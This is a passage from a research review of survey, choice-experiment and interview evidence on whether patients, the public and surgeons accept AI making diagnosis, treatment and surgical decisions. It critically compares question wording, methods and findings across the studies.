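Physical danger doesn't fully explain the pattern. Deciding insurance claims drew the most outright rejection, at 46%, although it involves no physical procedure. People may suspect that an insurer would set the machine to save money, or worry that a refused claim could leave a patient without treatment. The Pew Research Center figures can't separate these explanations. Either would matter for a program that selects patients for surgery, because whoever sets its threshold also decides how many operations somebody has to pay for.

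Of the same respondents, 30% said they would be comfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable. Yet 50% had been open to AI making a diagnosis, with or without a review.

Unlike the first question, the second concerned the respondent's own care, included treatment, asked about comfort instead of openness, and didn't promise a final human review. A local news report, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), paraphrases the second question as asking about a provider who "relied on AI", which could suggest a doctor who no longer uses her own judgment. Because the questions differed in all these ways at once, it is impossible to tell which difference caused the 20-point drop. Still, the gap between two answers from the same people in the same week is a reason not to treat any single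 percentage as the public's view.

Views also differ widely between groups. Asked whether AI in diagnosis and treatment would lead to better or worse health for patients, 55% of upper-income adults said better and 26% said worse. Among lower-income adults, 25% said better and 41% said worse. This complicates the argument for letting AI make decisions for patients who would otherwise see no surgeon, because if places without surgeons are also poorer, the argument applies most strongly to people who expect the least from AI. Older people, who have more operations than the young, were fairly hopeful, with 42% of those aged 65 and over expecting better health and 26% expecting worse.

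### Whether opinion is changing

Published surveys show conflicting trends. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of US adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed that AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. For the 2026 figures, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,007 adults from 16 to 20 January, nearly all of them online, using a panel that, like Pew's, relies on random selection. The margin of error was 3.5 points. If the 2024 sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than five points, so the ten-point fall is probably real.

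Pew Research Center, by contrast, found almost no overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve patients' health. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% to 45%, but this was roughly offset by a rise from 34% to 42% in the share of people aged 65 and over who expect an improvement. Citing the Gallup survey, Vaidya reports that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but Thompson's longer account of the same results contains no earlier figure for comparison.

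These findings are compatible, because a person can become less keen on AI in her own care while her expectations for patients in general stay the same. Ravi Tripathi, the chief health informatics officer at Ohio State's medical centre, attributes the fall in openness there to the usual cycle of hype and expects openness to rise again within two to five years. His forecast is a guess, and the growing pessimism among young adults, who will be patients for longest, counts against it.

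People's use of AI may differ from the opinions they give pollsters. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center says that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. The title of the pollster's own report, SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI to make important health decisions*, limits this finding to AI users, so the share of all adults would be smaller. Many people still seem to act on AI advice without consulting a doctor. Yet in Sacred Heart University's *SHU 2025 Health Care AI Poll* (2025), only a minority of US respondents thought AI should be allowed to make treatment recommendations without a doctor's approval.

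People can use chatbots for medical advice and still object to AI making medical decisions without being hypocritical. Someone who asks a chatbot about her knee can ignore the answer, ask again tomorrow or go to a doctor, so the chatbot only supports her decision. If a hospital's system determines whether she goes on an operating list, it makes a decision that would otherwise belong to her doctor and partly to her.

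### Why the percentages differ

Outside the United States, the broadest evidence comes from a survey of hospital patients in 43 countries, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Scimex's *Patients supportive of AI in healthcare but still want docs to make decisions* reports that around 57% supported the use of AI in healthcare facilities, and that attitudes varied with people's social background and familiarity with the technology. The patients also preferred AI systems that can explain their output and decisions led by doctors.

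That 57% is almost the same as Gallup's 56%, but the two figures measure different things. Supporting AI in a hospital could mean approving of software that flags a suspicious shadow on an X-ray. Put in order, the results look like this:

| Survey | What people judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 43 countries, in Scimex | AI used in healthcare facilities | about 57% |
| West Health-Gallup, in Thompson | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a doctor can override | 56% |
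| Pew Research Center | AI making a diagnosis, alone or with a human's final review | 50% |
| Ohio State Wexner Medical Center | AI as part of one's own care | 42% |
| Pew Research Center | AI in one's own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| West Health-Gallup, in Thompson | AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | AI making a diagnosis on its own | 3% |

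Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the wording of the questions, but the gap between 9% and 3% may also come partly from how the pollsters collected answers. Gallup's shares for reviewing images add up to more than 100%, so its respondents could approve of more than one arrangement, whereas Pew's had to pick one answer for each task. A respondent who would tolerate AI alone but would rather have a doctor check its work could therefore count towards Gallup's 9% and, in Pew's survey, towards the 47% who wanted a final review. It is fairer to compare Gallup's 56% with Pew's 50%, and a six-point difference is not surprising when the questions differ this much.

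Support for AI making decisions alone is consistently low in the surveys that cover it. In the Gallup and Pew results, it is 13% or lower for every clinical judgement, including reading a scan, choosing a drug and making a diagnosis. Prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues were about as reluctant to let AI write new prescriptions alone.

### Robots that operate

Of these surveys, *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to surgery. It appeared in November 2025 but reflects public opinion from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The researchers collected 1,221 responses from US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money, and paid each respondent 25 cents.

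Respondents read definitions of three technologies. A surgical extender moves only under a surgeon's control. A semi-autonomous robot gives the surgeon guidance based on the patient's information but does nothing without the surgeon's input. An autonomous robot performs tasks on its own. Respondents then rated statements about each on a seven-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

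Respondents were more favourable to extenders and semi-autonomous robots than to autonomous ones. By these definitions the semi-autonomous robot never acts independently, so respondents again preferred a machine that a doctor controls. People with more education and people in better health were more positive about autonomous robots. Age and previous surgery made no difference. Comfort with technology made very little difference, as its correlation with attitudes to autonomous surgery was 0.118, accounting for about 1.4% of the variation.

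Shen and colleagues also examined which beliefs might explain these attitudes. They measured five beliefs with a few questions each and fitted a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each belief predicts a person's overall attitude. Higher scores meant a more favourable view, so a positive coefficient for "time risk" means that people who worried less about delay and inconvenience liked the robots more. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answered the questions about each belief. Shen and colleagues consider values below 0.5 low.

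| Belief | Coefficient | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Time risk: loss of time and inconvenience | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Personal risk: physical safety | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Reliability: whether the robot keeps working properly | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Social risk: disapproval from friends and family | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.02 |
| Usefulness: better care | −0.33 (not significant) | 0.59 |

The paper concludes that safety, reliability and efficiency drive attitudes, and that surgeons should concentrate on these when they talk to patients. This is plausible, but the data barely support it. The survey used two questions to measure beliefs about safety. Their alpha of 0.22 means that the answers correlate at only about 0.12, so a person's answer to one barely predicted the answer to the other. The two questions probably didn't measure a single belief about safety. Among the beliefs with a significant effect,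 the survey measured only time risk consistently. Time risk also has the largest coefficient, yet the abstract says it has no significant impact. The abstract also says that income made no difference, although the paper's list of limitations says the survey didn't capture income.

Even a cleaner model would not show whether people dislike surgical robots because they think the robots are unsafe, or call them unsafe because they already dislike them.

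Shen and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through an online platform may attract younger and more technically minded people. They reply that the average age was close to that of patients who have the most common robotic procedure, and that earlier studies found Mechanical Turk results comparable with those of traditional surveys. Education is a greater concern than age because it was related to attitudes, while age was not. Three-quarters of the respondents had at least a college degree, so the survey probably overstates how favourably the wider public viewed autonomous surgery in 2020.

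It is also unclear what people imagine when they hear "robot". Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 21% of 747 respondents believed that surgical extenders acted autonomously during operations. The same ambiguity affects the European Commission's Eurobarometer polls of the 2010s, which asked Europeans how comfortable they would feel having a robot perform a medical operation on them. One respondent could have pictured a surgeon controlling a da Vinci and another a machine working alone. The answers therefore reflect feelings about the word "robot" as much as about any particular arrangement in an operating theatre.

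Shen and colleagues mention in passing that Palmisciano and colleagues found patients more favourable to autonomous technology in non-invasive work, such as planning an operation or reading the scans beforehand, than in surgery itself. This may be the most relevant finding for the choice of whether to operate. That choice is also non-invasive in the sense that the software doesn't touch anyone. But a wrong choice can send a patient to an operation she didn't need, and people who approve of software for planning may not have had that in mind.

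### Questions that mention no operation

A survey question would have to be much more specific to test acceptance of an autonomous surgical decision. The woman with the probable glioblastoma might be asked: "An AI system has decided that you should have brain surgery. About one patient in ten is left with an impairment such as lost speech. A surgeon could cancel the operation but has not looked at your case. Would you go ahead?" Gallup's question about treatment decisions covers both this case and a choice between two creams for a rash. Respondents had to imagine the stakes themselves, and those who thought of a rash may have answered quite differently from those who thought of a tumour.

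The reported questions also don't specify how accurate the AI is. People who reject AI acting alone may believe that a human should make such decisions whatever the error rates, or they may assume that the AI makes more mistakes, in which case good evidence could change their minds. Choice experiments, which test how people's choices change as a system's accuracy and supervision vary, are better suited to distinguishing between these two reasons.

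Answers about an imagined illness are also a poor guide to what people do when they are ill. Fear could make a patient want to stay with her surgeon, while a nine-month wait for an appointment could make her accept a machine she had told Gallup she would never trust. Feeling "comfortable" is an imprecise measure of acceptance, because many people consent to surgery with a human surgeon without feeling comfortable about it.

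A hospital doesn't need majority support to offer autonomous decisions. If it offered them only to patients who wanted them, 9% of adults would still be a substantial number of people, and the rest could see a surgeon. This would work only if patients knew about the AI and could refuse it. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, which draws on the same June 2026 survey, reports that 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. It also reports that 46% didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI on them.

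## Experiments on what makes a machine's decision acceptable

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether people who reject AI acting alone fear its mistakes or want a doctor in charge however accurate the AI is. In a Danish experiment, having a responsible physician mattered about seven times as much to participants as the AI's performance. But every system in that experiment was at least as good as a physician, and in experiments where accuracy varied more, it was often the most important factor.

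### How the experiments work

In a vignette experiment, people read a short scenario and say what they think of it. Researchers write versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a surgeon or a program made the decision, and randomly assign each reader one version. If the groups' opinions differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference.

A choice experiment changes several details at once and makes people trade one against another. In this invented example, a patient chooses between two systems that decide whether she needs an operation:

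| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| A surgeon approves each decision | Yes | No |
| The patient gets reasons | Yes | Yes |

If she picks System 1, she accepts five more wrong decisions per hundred in return for a surgeon's approval. Researchers learn little else from one choice, but after hundreds of people have each made a dozen, they can use a statistical model to give every level of every feature a score, called a part-worth. A system's total is the sum of its part-worths, and people should choose systems with higher totals more often.

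Suppose the part-worths are −0.5 for 10 errors and 0.5 for 5 errors, 1.5 with a surgeon's approval and −1.5 without it, and 0.5 with reasons and −0.5 without them. System 1 then totals 1.5 and System 2 totals −0.5. In the usual (logit) model, the probability of choosing System 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

A feature's importance weight is the distance between its best and worst part-worths, divided by the sum of those distances for all features:

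Weight = range of the feature / sum of all ranges

The ranges here are 1 for errors, 3 for approval and 1 for reasons, so the weights are 20%, 60% and 20%. These weights depend on the levels the researchers chose. If they had also included a system that was wrong 30 times in 100, and every five extra errors subtracted one unit, the range for errors would be 5. The weight for errors would rise to 56% and the weight for approval would fall to 33%, even though the participants' preferences had not changed.

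### A responsible physician in Denmark

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) ran a choice experiment with 1,027 Danish adults, reported in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They first held two focus groups to find out which features of medical AI people cared about, and settled on six. Each respondent then completed 12 tasks. In each task, they chose one of three AI systems to diagnose them or suggest a treatment, or answered "None of these".

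| Feature | Best level (part-worth) | Worst level (part-worth) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician (1.900) | System (−1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | None available (−0.836) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | System tested for bias (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | As good as a physician (−0.319) | 6.6% |
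| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only (0.060) | Less and very severe (−0.060) | 1.5% |

Recalculating the weights from these part-worths gives slightly different figures (48.1% for responsibility), probably because the software calculates weights for each respondent before averaging them.

On average, having a physician responsible for the decisions made up for the worst available level of every other feature that mattered much. If a physician is responsible for a system's decisions, but the system offers no explanation, performs no better than a physician and has not been tested for bias, its part-worths for those four features add up to 0.14. A system that is best on the other three features but is itself responsible for its decisions totals 0.08.

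It is less clear what respondents wanted the physician to do. "Responsible for the decision" could mean that she makes it, or that she answers for it if it goes wrong. On the second reading, software could make autonomous decisions as long as a physician was accountable for them.

The low weight for performance needs the most careful interpretation. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce a system known to be worse than a trained professional, so they left that option out, and they acknowledge that including it would probably have raised the weight. They also described performance in words, and "significantly better" could mean one fewer mistake in a thousand cases or one fewer in ten. The result shows that people would give up an unspecified improvement on a physician's performance to keep a physician responsible, but not that they would tolerate a less accurate system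 for the same reason.

The tiny weight for severity is also weak evidence about surgery, because the feature described the range of diseases for which a hospital would use the system. It did not tell respondents that they themselves might die, so the result does not establish whether people mind AI more when they are gravely ill.

Performance mattered more to younger, better educated and urban respondents, but not enough to change the overall ranking. People who had recently had more contact with the health service weighted the features much like everyone else, which is mildly reassuring because most respondents were imagining the situation. Danes may also be unusual in their trust in physicians, which 89% of respondents had to some degree or a lot, and having a physician responsible matters less to someone who distrusts doctors.

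### What happens when accuracy can vary

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies containing 28 choice experiments, including the Danish one. The researchers who ran the experiments most often asked about usability, especially how a system presents its results, but presentation was also the feature that most often ranked last in importance. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, ranked first in 17 of the 30 settings the review compared.

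That count is rough, partly because one Australian experiment accounts for four of the 17, having covered diagnosis and management for both heart disease and depression. Six experiments also didn't include effectiveness, so it couldn't have come first in them.

Zhang and colleagues classify only five experiments as including responsibility. Responsibility mattered most to respondents in the Danish experiment and in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a Singapore survey of 596 people that tested very similar features. Effectiveness mattered most in the other three, two of which were on breast cancer screening. Differences between countries or diseases could explain the split, but so could the levels of accuracy each experiment offered. Zhang and colleagues point to a Chinese experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while waiting time for a diagnosis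 ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. Those ranges would make accuracy look more important than speed, regardless of how much people valued either.

Zhang and colleagues report two Australian experiments by Lewandowska and colleagues on radiation therapy for cancer, where the stakes are closer to those of surgery. In one, 82 professionals valued keeping accuracy at its current level, rather than letting it fall, at 111 minutes of time. They valued having AI assist rather than act autonomously at 32 minutes. In the other, 533 members of the public would pay about $79 for assistance over autonomy, more than for any other feature the researchers priced. Effectiveness was still the most important feature in both experiments. These respondents seem to have wanted accuracy first and a human in charge as well, a more ordinary attitude than the Danish weights alone suggest.

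The review describes none of its experiments as being about whether to operate. In the closest one, researchers asked 109 Dutch trauma surgeons about a decision-support app.

The studies report their methods fairly well, meeting 84% of a 26-item checklist on average. But only 14 of the 27 report whether they randomised parts of the survey, such as the order of the tasks, and only 15 report how well their statistical model performed. The researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but readers can't check. Only one experiment examined whether some people answered more randomly than others. This matters for AI because someone who doesn't understand a question about algorithms will choose almost at random, and her confusion may then appear as indifference in the results.

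The review's broad ranking of features is more trustworthy than any single price it reports, because the review also contains errors. One row of its price table converts 0.83 yuan to $0.85, while another converts 0.839 yuan to $0.12. The text describes the $79 as the price of less uncertainty, but the table lists it as the price of assistance over autonomy.

### A program that runs a waiting list

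Psychologists at the University of Essex tested autonomous decisions more directly in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024). They asked people in Britain about centres that decide which patients see a specialist first for non-emergency care, such as physiotherapy. Either human staff or a computer program made the decisions.

Researchers first asked 50 people what makes someone good at this job, then had a larger group rate how capable staff and programs were. The larger group rated staff higher on understanding and flexibility and on emotional experience, and programs higher on avoiding mistakes and bias. They still found it much more acceptable for staff to decide, at 3.95 on a five-point scale against 2.93 for programs.

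In the next experiment, 300 people judged 40 centres each. Half of them judged centres run by staff and half judged centres run by programs. An imaginary review panel had given every centre one to five stars on each of the four qualities, and participants rated how far they agreed that the centre should make the decisions. With performance held equal, staff scored 0.31 points higher. Dividing that gap by what one extra star was worth gives the improvement that a program needed to catch up:

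| Quality | Rise in rating per extra star | Extra stars needed to match staff |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Shows no bias | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Understands, communicates and adapts | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| Experiences emotion | 0.14 | 2.2 |

A program with four stars for avoiding errors and an average three for everything else was at least as acceptable as staff with three stars throughout. Raising the program's rating for emotion instead, even to the maximum of five stars, was not enough to make it as acceptable as the staff.

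A program could be "at least as acceptable" as the average staff-run centre without being very acceptable, because participants rated that centre 2.90, just below the middle of the scale. They rated a program with a perfect score for avoiding errors only 3.39.

In a side-by-side comparison, 153 other people slightly preferred staff to a program when the two performed equally, by 0.24 points on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they preferred the program if it was one step better than staff on any one of understanding, bias or errors. In a final experiment, Rolison and colleagues told some participants that the centre had to follow fixed rules and others that it had to devise its own. They expected people to favour staff more strongly when the centre devised its own rules, but found no significant difference.

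These results seem to contradict earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, which Rolison and colleagues summarise. Participants preferred a physician's assessment of their health even when told that a program performed as well or better. They appeared to believe that programs overlook what is unusual about a patient, since the preference weakened when the assessment was for an average person. Consistency is attractive for a waiting list, which compares many people by the same rules, but a decision about brain surgery concerns one person. Longoni and colleagues' result is therefore probably the better guide to how a patient would react to such a decision.

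### Whether machines face a stricter standard

The Essex participants held the program to a slightly stricter standard than staff. It had to make fewer errors to be equally acceptable, but when people compared the two directly, a difference of about 0.43 of a step (0.24/0.56) was enough. The referral rule worked out earlier would set a slightly more lenient standard for a machine than for staff in a physiotherapy queue, because the machine saves time. Participants may have ignored that saving, since their task gave them no reason to think about it.

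Results measured in stars and steps can't be converted into deaths. To test the standard for surgery, researchers could tell people that surgeons choose wrongly for 5 patients in 100, vary the figure for the machine, and find the point at which people are equally willing to accept either. If that point were 2 in 100, people would be demanding that the machine make fewer than half as many errors as surgeons. Repeating the test with operations that kill 1 patient in 1,000 and 1 in 20 would show whether people demand more of the machine when the operation is more dangerous. The Danish and Essex experiments did neither, so they don't show whether the machine's small handicap in a physiotherapy queue would become a large one in an operating theatre.

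### One consent conversation under three labels

Before an operation, someone has to explain its risks and obtain the patient's consent. In Britain and Australia, surgeons often leave this to a junior doctor. In *Is Consent‑GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) tested how people would feel about leaving it to an AI system. They showed 376 people in the UK the same transcript of a surgical consent interview and told each of them, at random, that the treating surgeon, a junior doctor or a system called Consent-GPT had conducted it.

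| Who supposedly sought consent | Consent was valid | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Treating surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |

The label alone lowered satisfaction by 37 percentage points but lowered belief that the consent was valid by only 10. At least 28% of the people in the Consent-GPT group must have thought the consent was valid but not been satisfied with it. A hospital that asked patients only whether they accepted the process would miss most of their dissatisfaction.

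Allen and colleagues also asked whether a patient who suffered a complication would be justified in suing the hospital. People were slightly more inclined to say yes if AI had sought the patient's consent. Whether the patient had been properly warned of the risk predicted people's answers more strongly than whether the warning came from AI.

This is closer to surgery than a physiotherapy queue, but Consent-GPT only gives information, and the patient decides whether to have the operation. The discomfort therefore can't come from a machine overruling anyone, but it may come from the loss of human contact. Allen and colleagues would try to preserve that contact by letting AI supply information while clinicians stay involved. Using identical transcripts also leaves out a possible advantage of software, which could answer a patient's questions for an hour when a junior doctor has ten minutes.

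### Raising the AI's role step by step

Comparing only a human with a machine doesn't show how acceptance changes at the levels of automation in between. If people rate human-led planning at 6 out of 7 and machine-led planning at 3, acceptance might fall steadily as the machine takes on more, or it might stay at 6 until the last step and then drop to 3. In the second case, a hospital could automate much of the planning before patients objected.

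Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, plan to find out with at least 300 Romanian adults. Each will imagine needing facial reconstruction after an injury and read four scenarios:

- The AI highlights bone and tissue on a scan, and the surgeon makes every decision.
- The AI proposes three surgical plans, and the surgeon chooses and may adjust one.
- The AI simulates how the patient's face would look after each option, and the surgeon discusses the images with her before deciding.
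- The AI produces a complete plan, which the surgeon reviews but rarely changes.

After each scenario, participants will rate how acceptable and risky it seems, how much they trust it, and how much responsibility the surgeon, the hospital and the developer should bear for an error. They will read the scenarios in one of four orders, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the AI's role from the effects of tiredness and earlier scenarios. They will also say how much control the AI seemed to have and how sophisticated it seemed, because people might rate a scenario lower just for sounding complicated.

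Dina and colleagues expect the largest drop at the last step. They had not started collecting data when they published the protocol in September 2026, and a pilot with 50 people has to come first.

The researchers acknowledge that participants will not be injured or in pain, and will not have talked to the surgeon who would operate, although a surgeon's endorsement can change a patient's mind considerably. They therefore trust the order in which people will rank the scenarios more than the ratings. People who see all four scenarios may also guess the study's purpose and exaggerate the differences.

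The last scenario is less autonomous than its label, "autonomous planning", suggests. A surgeon still reviews each plan, so whether she really makes the decision depends on how carefully she reads it. Every scenario begins with a patient who needs surgery. To learn whether people would let a machine make the management decision, the researchers would have to add a scenario in which the AI decides whether the reconstruction is worth its risks.

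## What surgical patients and surgeons say about the surgeon's role

In interviews, people who have had surgery mostly welcome AI as an adviser but want a surgeon to make the decisions that could disable them. Surgeons mostly want the same, and they hold AI that chooses treatments to a higher standard than AI that reads scans. It is less clear whether either group would accept AI making these decisions if a surgeon checked them, explained them and took responsibility for them.

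### Patients who have had an operation

The interviews that most directly addressed machine autonomy took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in 2025. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, questioned 50 people who had recently had robotic or non-robotic surgery there. They asked about a robot that could make some decisions during an operation and act without the surgeon's direct control. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and mixed open questions with five-point scales.

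Overall, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation. This fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (the paper's abstract says 46%) and 14% if it controlled decisions that could cause a disability. Wu and colleagues counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so not all of the other 86% refused. Even if the sample of 50 had been random, the true figure behind the 14% could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. But the drop from 56% to 14% is too large to attribute to chance, since the same people answered both questions.

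Patients were also less willing to accept the robot for operations they saw as riskier. They said they would sooner accept it for removing an appendix than for brain surgery, where a mistake means "you're just screwed for life", as a 59-year-old woman put it. The Danish choice experiment couldn't show whether people mind AI more when more is at stake, but these interviews suggest that they do. The reason is less certain, because brain surgery is also more complicated than removing an appendix, and patients said they doubted that the robot could manage complex procedures. A good safety record might therefore win some of them over.

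Patients feared a glitch that came too late for the surgeon to correct. They also feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over. Patients gave reasons in favour of robots too. One man disliked being the fifth or sixth operation of a tired surgeon's day, and a woman who had travelled four hours for surgery hoped that robots would bring it to her local hospital. The interviewers had described several benefits of the robots beforehand, so some of these reasons may repeat what patients had been told. All 50 patients expected a surgeon to be in the room, which limits how far a robot could help a hospital without a surgeon.

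In *Patient perspectives on AI-based decision support in surgery*, Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues (2025) asked 19 Dutch patients about a choice surgeons make during bowel surgery. After removing a piece of bowel, a surgeon can join the two ends or bring one end out through the abdomen as a stoma, which empties into a bag. A join sometimes leaks, which can be fatal. During the operation, software could estimate the risk of a leak.

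The 19 patients, who had all had colorectal surgery, took part in four focus groups and seven interviews about software that would help choose the type of operation, but not whether to operate. They liked the idea as long as the surgeon remained the main decision-maker, could override the software and recorded her decisions openly. They also wanted surgeons to consider what life with a stoma would be like for the individual patient. Because the patient is unconscious when the software gives its prediction, a surgeon or a machine can respect her wishes only if someone asked about them beforehand.

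Gould, Dowsey and colleagues (2023) studied the decision to have surgery at all in *Patients’ Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*. In 2021, they held telephone interviews with 20 people who had had a knee replacement at a Melbourne hospital. They deliberately recruited people who had suffered complications, who made up 11 of the 20. By the time these patients met their surgeon, most saw an operation as their only option, and some thought it was their job to persuade the surgeon. They could see AI helping them make the case, but they did not want anyone to use it to deny them surgery.

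They split evenly on who should have the final say if the patient wants to use AI and the surgeon doesn't. They also split evenly on whether they would prefer an understandable system that performs reasonably well or an opaque one that performs excellently. One woman compared the opaque system to the laser cutter in her wood workshop, which she uses without knowing how it works.

Interviews with 20 people can show what views some patients hold and why. Gould and colleagues stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes. This is a reasonable way to collect the range of opinions in a group, but it doesn't show how common each opinion is, so the even splits in Melbourne don't mean that knee patients in general are evenly divided. The findings also depend on who agrees to take part. Gould and colleagues approached 42 people to recruit 20, and Wu and colleagues contacted 572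 to recruit 50, though many of the rest were ineligible.

All three teams interviewed only people who had had surgery, so a larger sample recruited in the same way would still leave out patients whom surgeons had turned away. Their views matter because a machine that made the management decision would also turn patients away. People whom a surgeon has refused might think much less of surgeons' judgement, or be much more afraid of a second gatekeeper.

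### Families facing glioblastoma

In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) studied a choice closer to the one facing the woman with the probable glioblastoma. Between February and October 2025, they interviewed 13 patients with this cancer, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons in the United States. They used the example of a model that Washington University in St. Louis is developing to predict, from a brain scan and other health data, how long a patient will live and how well she will function. The interviewers told participants that the model was 90% accurate for life expectancy and that doctors would review its output.

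One caregiver said of such a prediction, "I don't know that we would've had surgery". The family had believed that the operation would give the patient another year, but it made little difference. For this caregiver, a better prediction would have been valuable because the family could have refused the operation. This account supports making predictions more accurate, but not letting either a surgeon or a machine act on them alone.

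The three groups worried about different things:

| Concern about predicting a patient's prognosis | Patients (of 13) | Caregivers (of 14) | Neurosurgeons (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction may be inaccurate or may not fit the patient | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| The patient may lose hope | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| The neurosurgeon may rely on it too much | 1 | 2 | 5 |

These figures count only the people who raised a concern. A neurosurgeon who didn't mention hope might still have agreed that it mattered, and neurosurgeons had only 30 minutes to talk, while patients and caregivers had 60. It's still plausible that the neurosurgeons thought mostly about bad data and its consequences, while patients and caregivers also thought about what it would be like to hear the prediction. Not all the patients and caregivers wanted a doctor to soften it. One patient had worried that her doctors wouldn't be frank with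 her because she was so upset, and she liked the idea of a prediction without emotion. A caregiver thought the lack of emotion made the model seem cold.

Several people the team invited were too ill or too busy to take part, and all 27 patients and caregivers who did were white. The university's neurosurgery department, which is building the model, helped recruit participants, so people who distrusted the department were probably less likely to volunteer.

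### What surgeons ask of a machine

The larger surveys of surgeons date from 2020 to 2023, so they record reactions to weaker AI systems than today's. In the most useful one, a German survey from 2021, Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues asked surgeons what level of error they would accept from AI in two kinds of work (*The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Of the 357 surgeons they contacted, 161 took part, about three-quarters of them from university hospitals.

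| AI's errors should be no worse than those of | Screening for disease | Treatment decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor with under 5 years' experience | 16 | 10 |
| A doctor with 5 to 10 years' experience | 28 | 13 |
| A doctor with 10 to 15 years' experience | 38 | 30 |
| A specialist with over 15 years' experience | 37 | 52 |
| AI should do better than that specialist | 29 | 43 |

For treatment decisions, 59% of the 161 surgeons wanted AI to match or beat a specialist with more than 15 years' experience, a stricter standard than the average surgeon. Only 27% insisted that it be better than the specialist. For screening, 41% wanted AI to at least match such a specialist. The treatment question gave "indication for surgery" as an example, so it covered the management decision, but it also covered drugs and complications.

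It is unclear whether they had an autonomous machine in mind, because the question refers to AI "used to make treatment decisions", while the paper describes the results as being about support for such decisions. Pecqueux and colleagues also described two workflows in which an experienced specialist makes the final decision. 85% would consider using a workflow in which the specialist reviews both the images and the AI's results before making a diagnosis, and 70% would consider one in which AI analyses the patient's data and the specialist then chooses a treatment. Leaving the decision to a specialist therefore didn't satisfy everyone. Some may have objected to the second workflow because its description doesn't say that the specialist looks at the original data.

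Layard Horsfall, Palmisciano and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes of the Surgical Team Toward Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, asked 33 staff at one neurosurgical unit open questions and used the answers to write six scenarios. In September 2020, 100 people from 25 countries judged the scenarios. Sixty were surgeons, and the rest were mainly anaesthetists and nurses. Of the 100, 66% agreed with a robotic arm that chooses the length and path of spinal screws and inserts them itself, but only 49% agreed with a system that telephones patients after they go home and books their follow-up. They evidently considered more than the physical danger of a task, and some of the original 33 had worried about losing the human touch.

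That 66% is weak evidence of views on AI choosing patients for surgery, because no scenario let AI decide whether to operate. The team also recruited through social media and email, which probably attracted people interested in AI. In the same group's earlier survey, patients and relatives were comfortable with partly autonomous surgery in general but less so when they imagined being the patient. The staff only had to imagine being on the surgical team.

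Two other surveys suggest what surgeons wanted from a risk tool at the time. *Perceptions of Canadian vascular surgeons toward artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022) reports that 56% of 50 respondents thought AI would be useful for selecting patients, while 42% were concerned about errors that harm patients. In *Surgeons’ perspectives on artificial intelligence to support clinical decision-making* (2023), an international survey, trauma and emergency surgeons rated the importance of 11 aids to decision-making. AI came tenth, with 3.56 out of 5, compared with 4.40 for training, 4.25 for guidelines, 4.19 for team meetings and 4.10 for time spent with patients.

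In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) observed teams from four hospitals in Denmark and Norway as they acted out the conferences where specialists agree on each patient's treatment. The 28 participants, 19 of them surgeons, discussed the records of 24 real patients from another hospital. In half the conferences, they also saw each patient's risk group from AID-SURG, a model that predicts the chance of dying within a year of colorectal cancer surgery.

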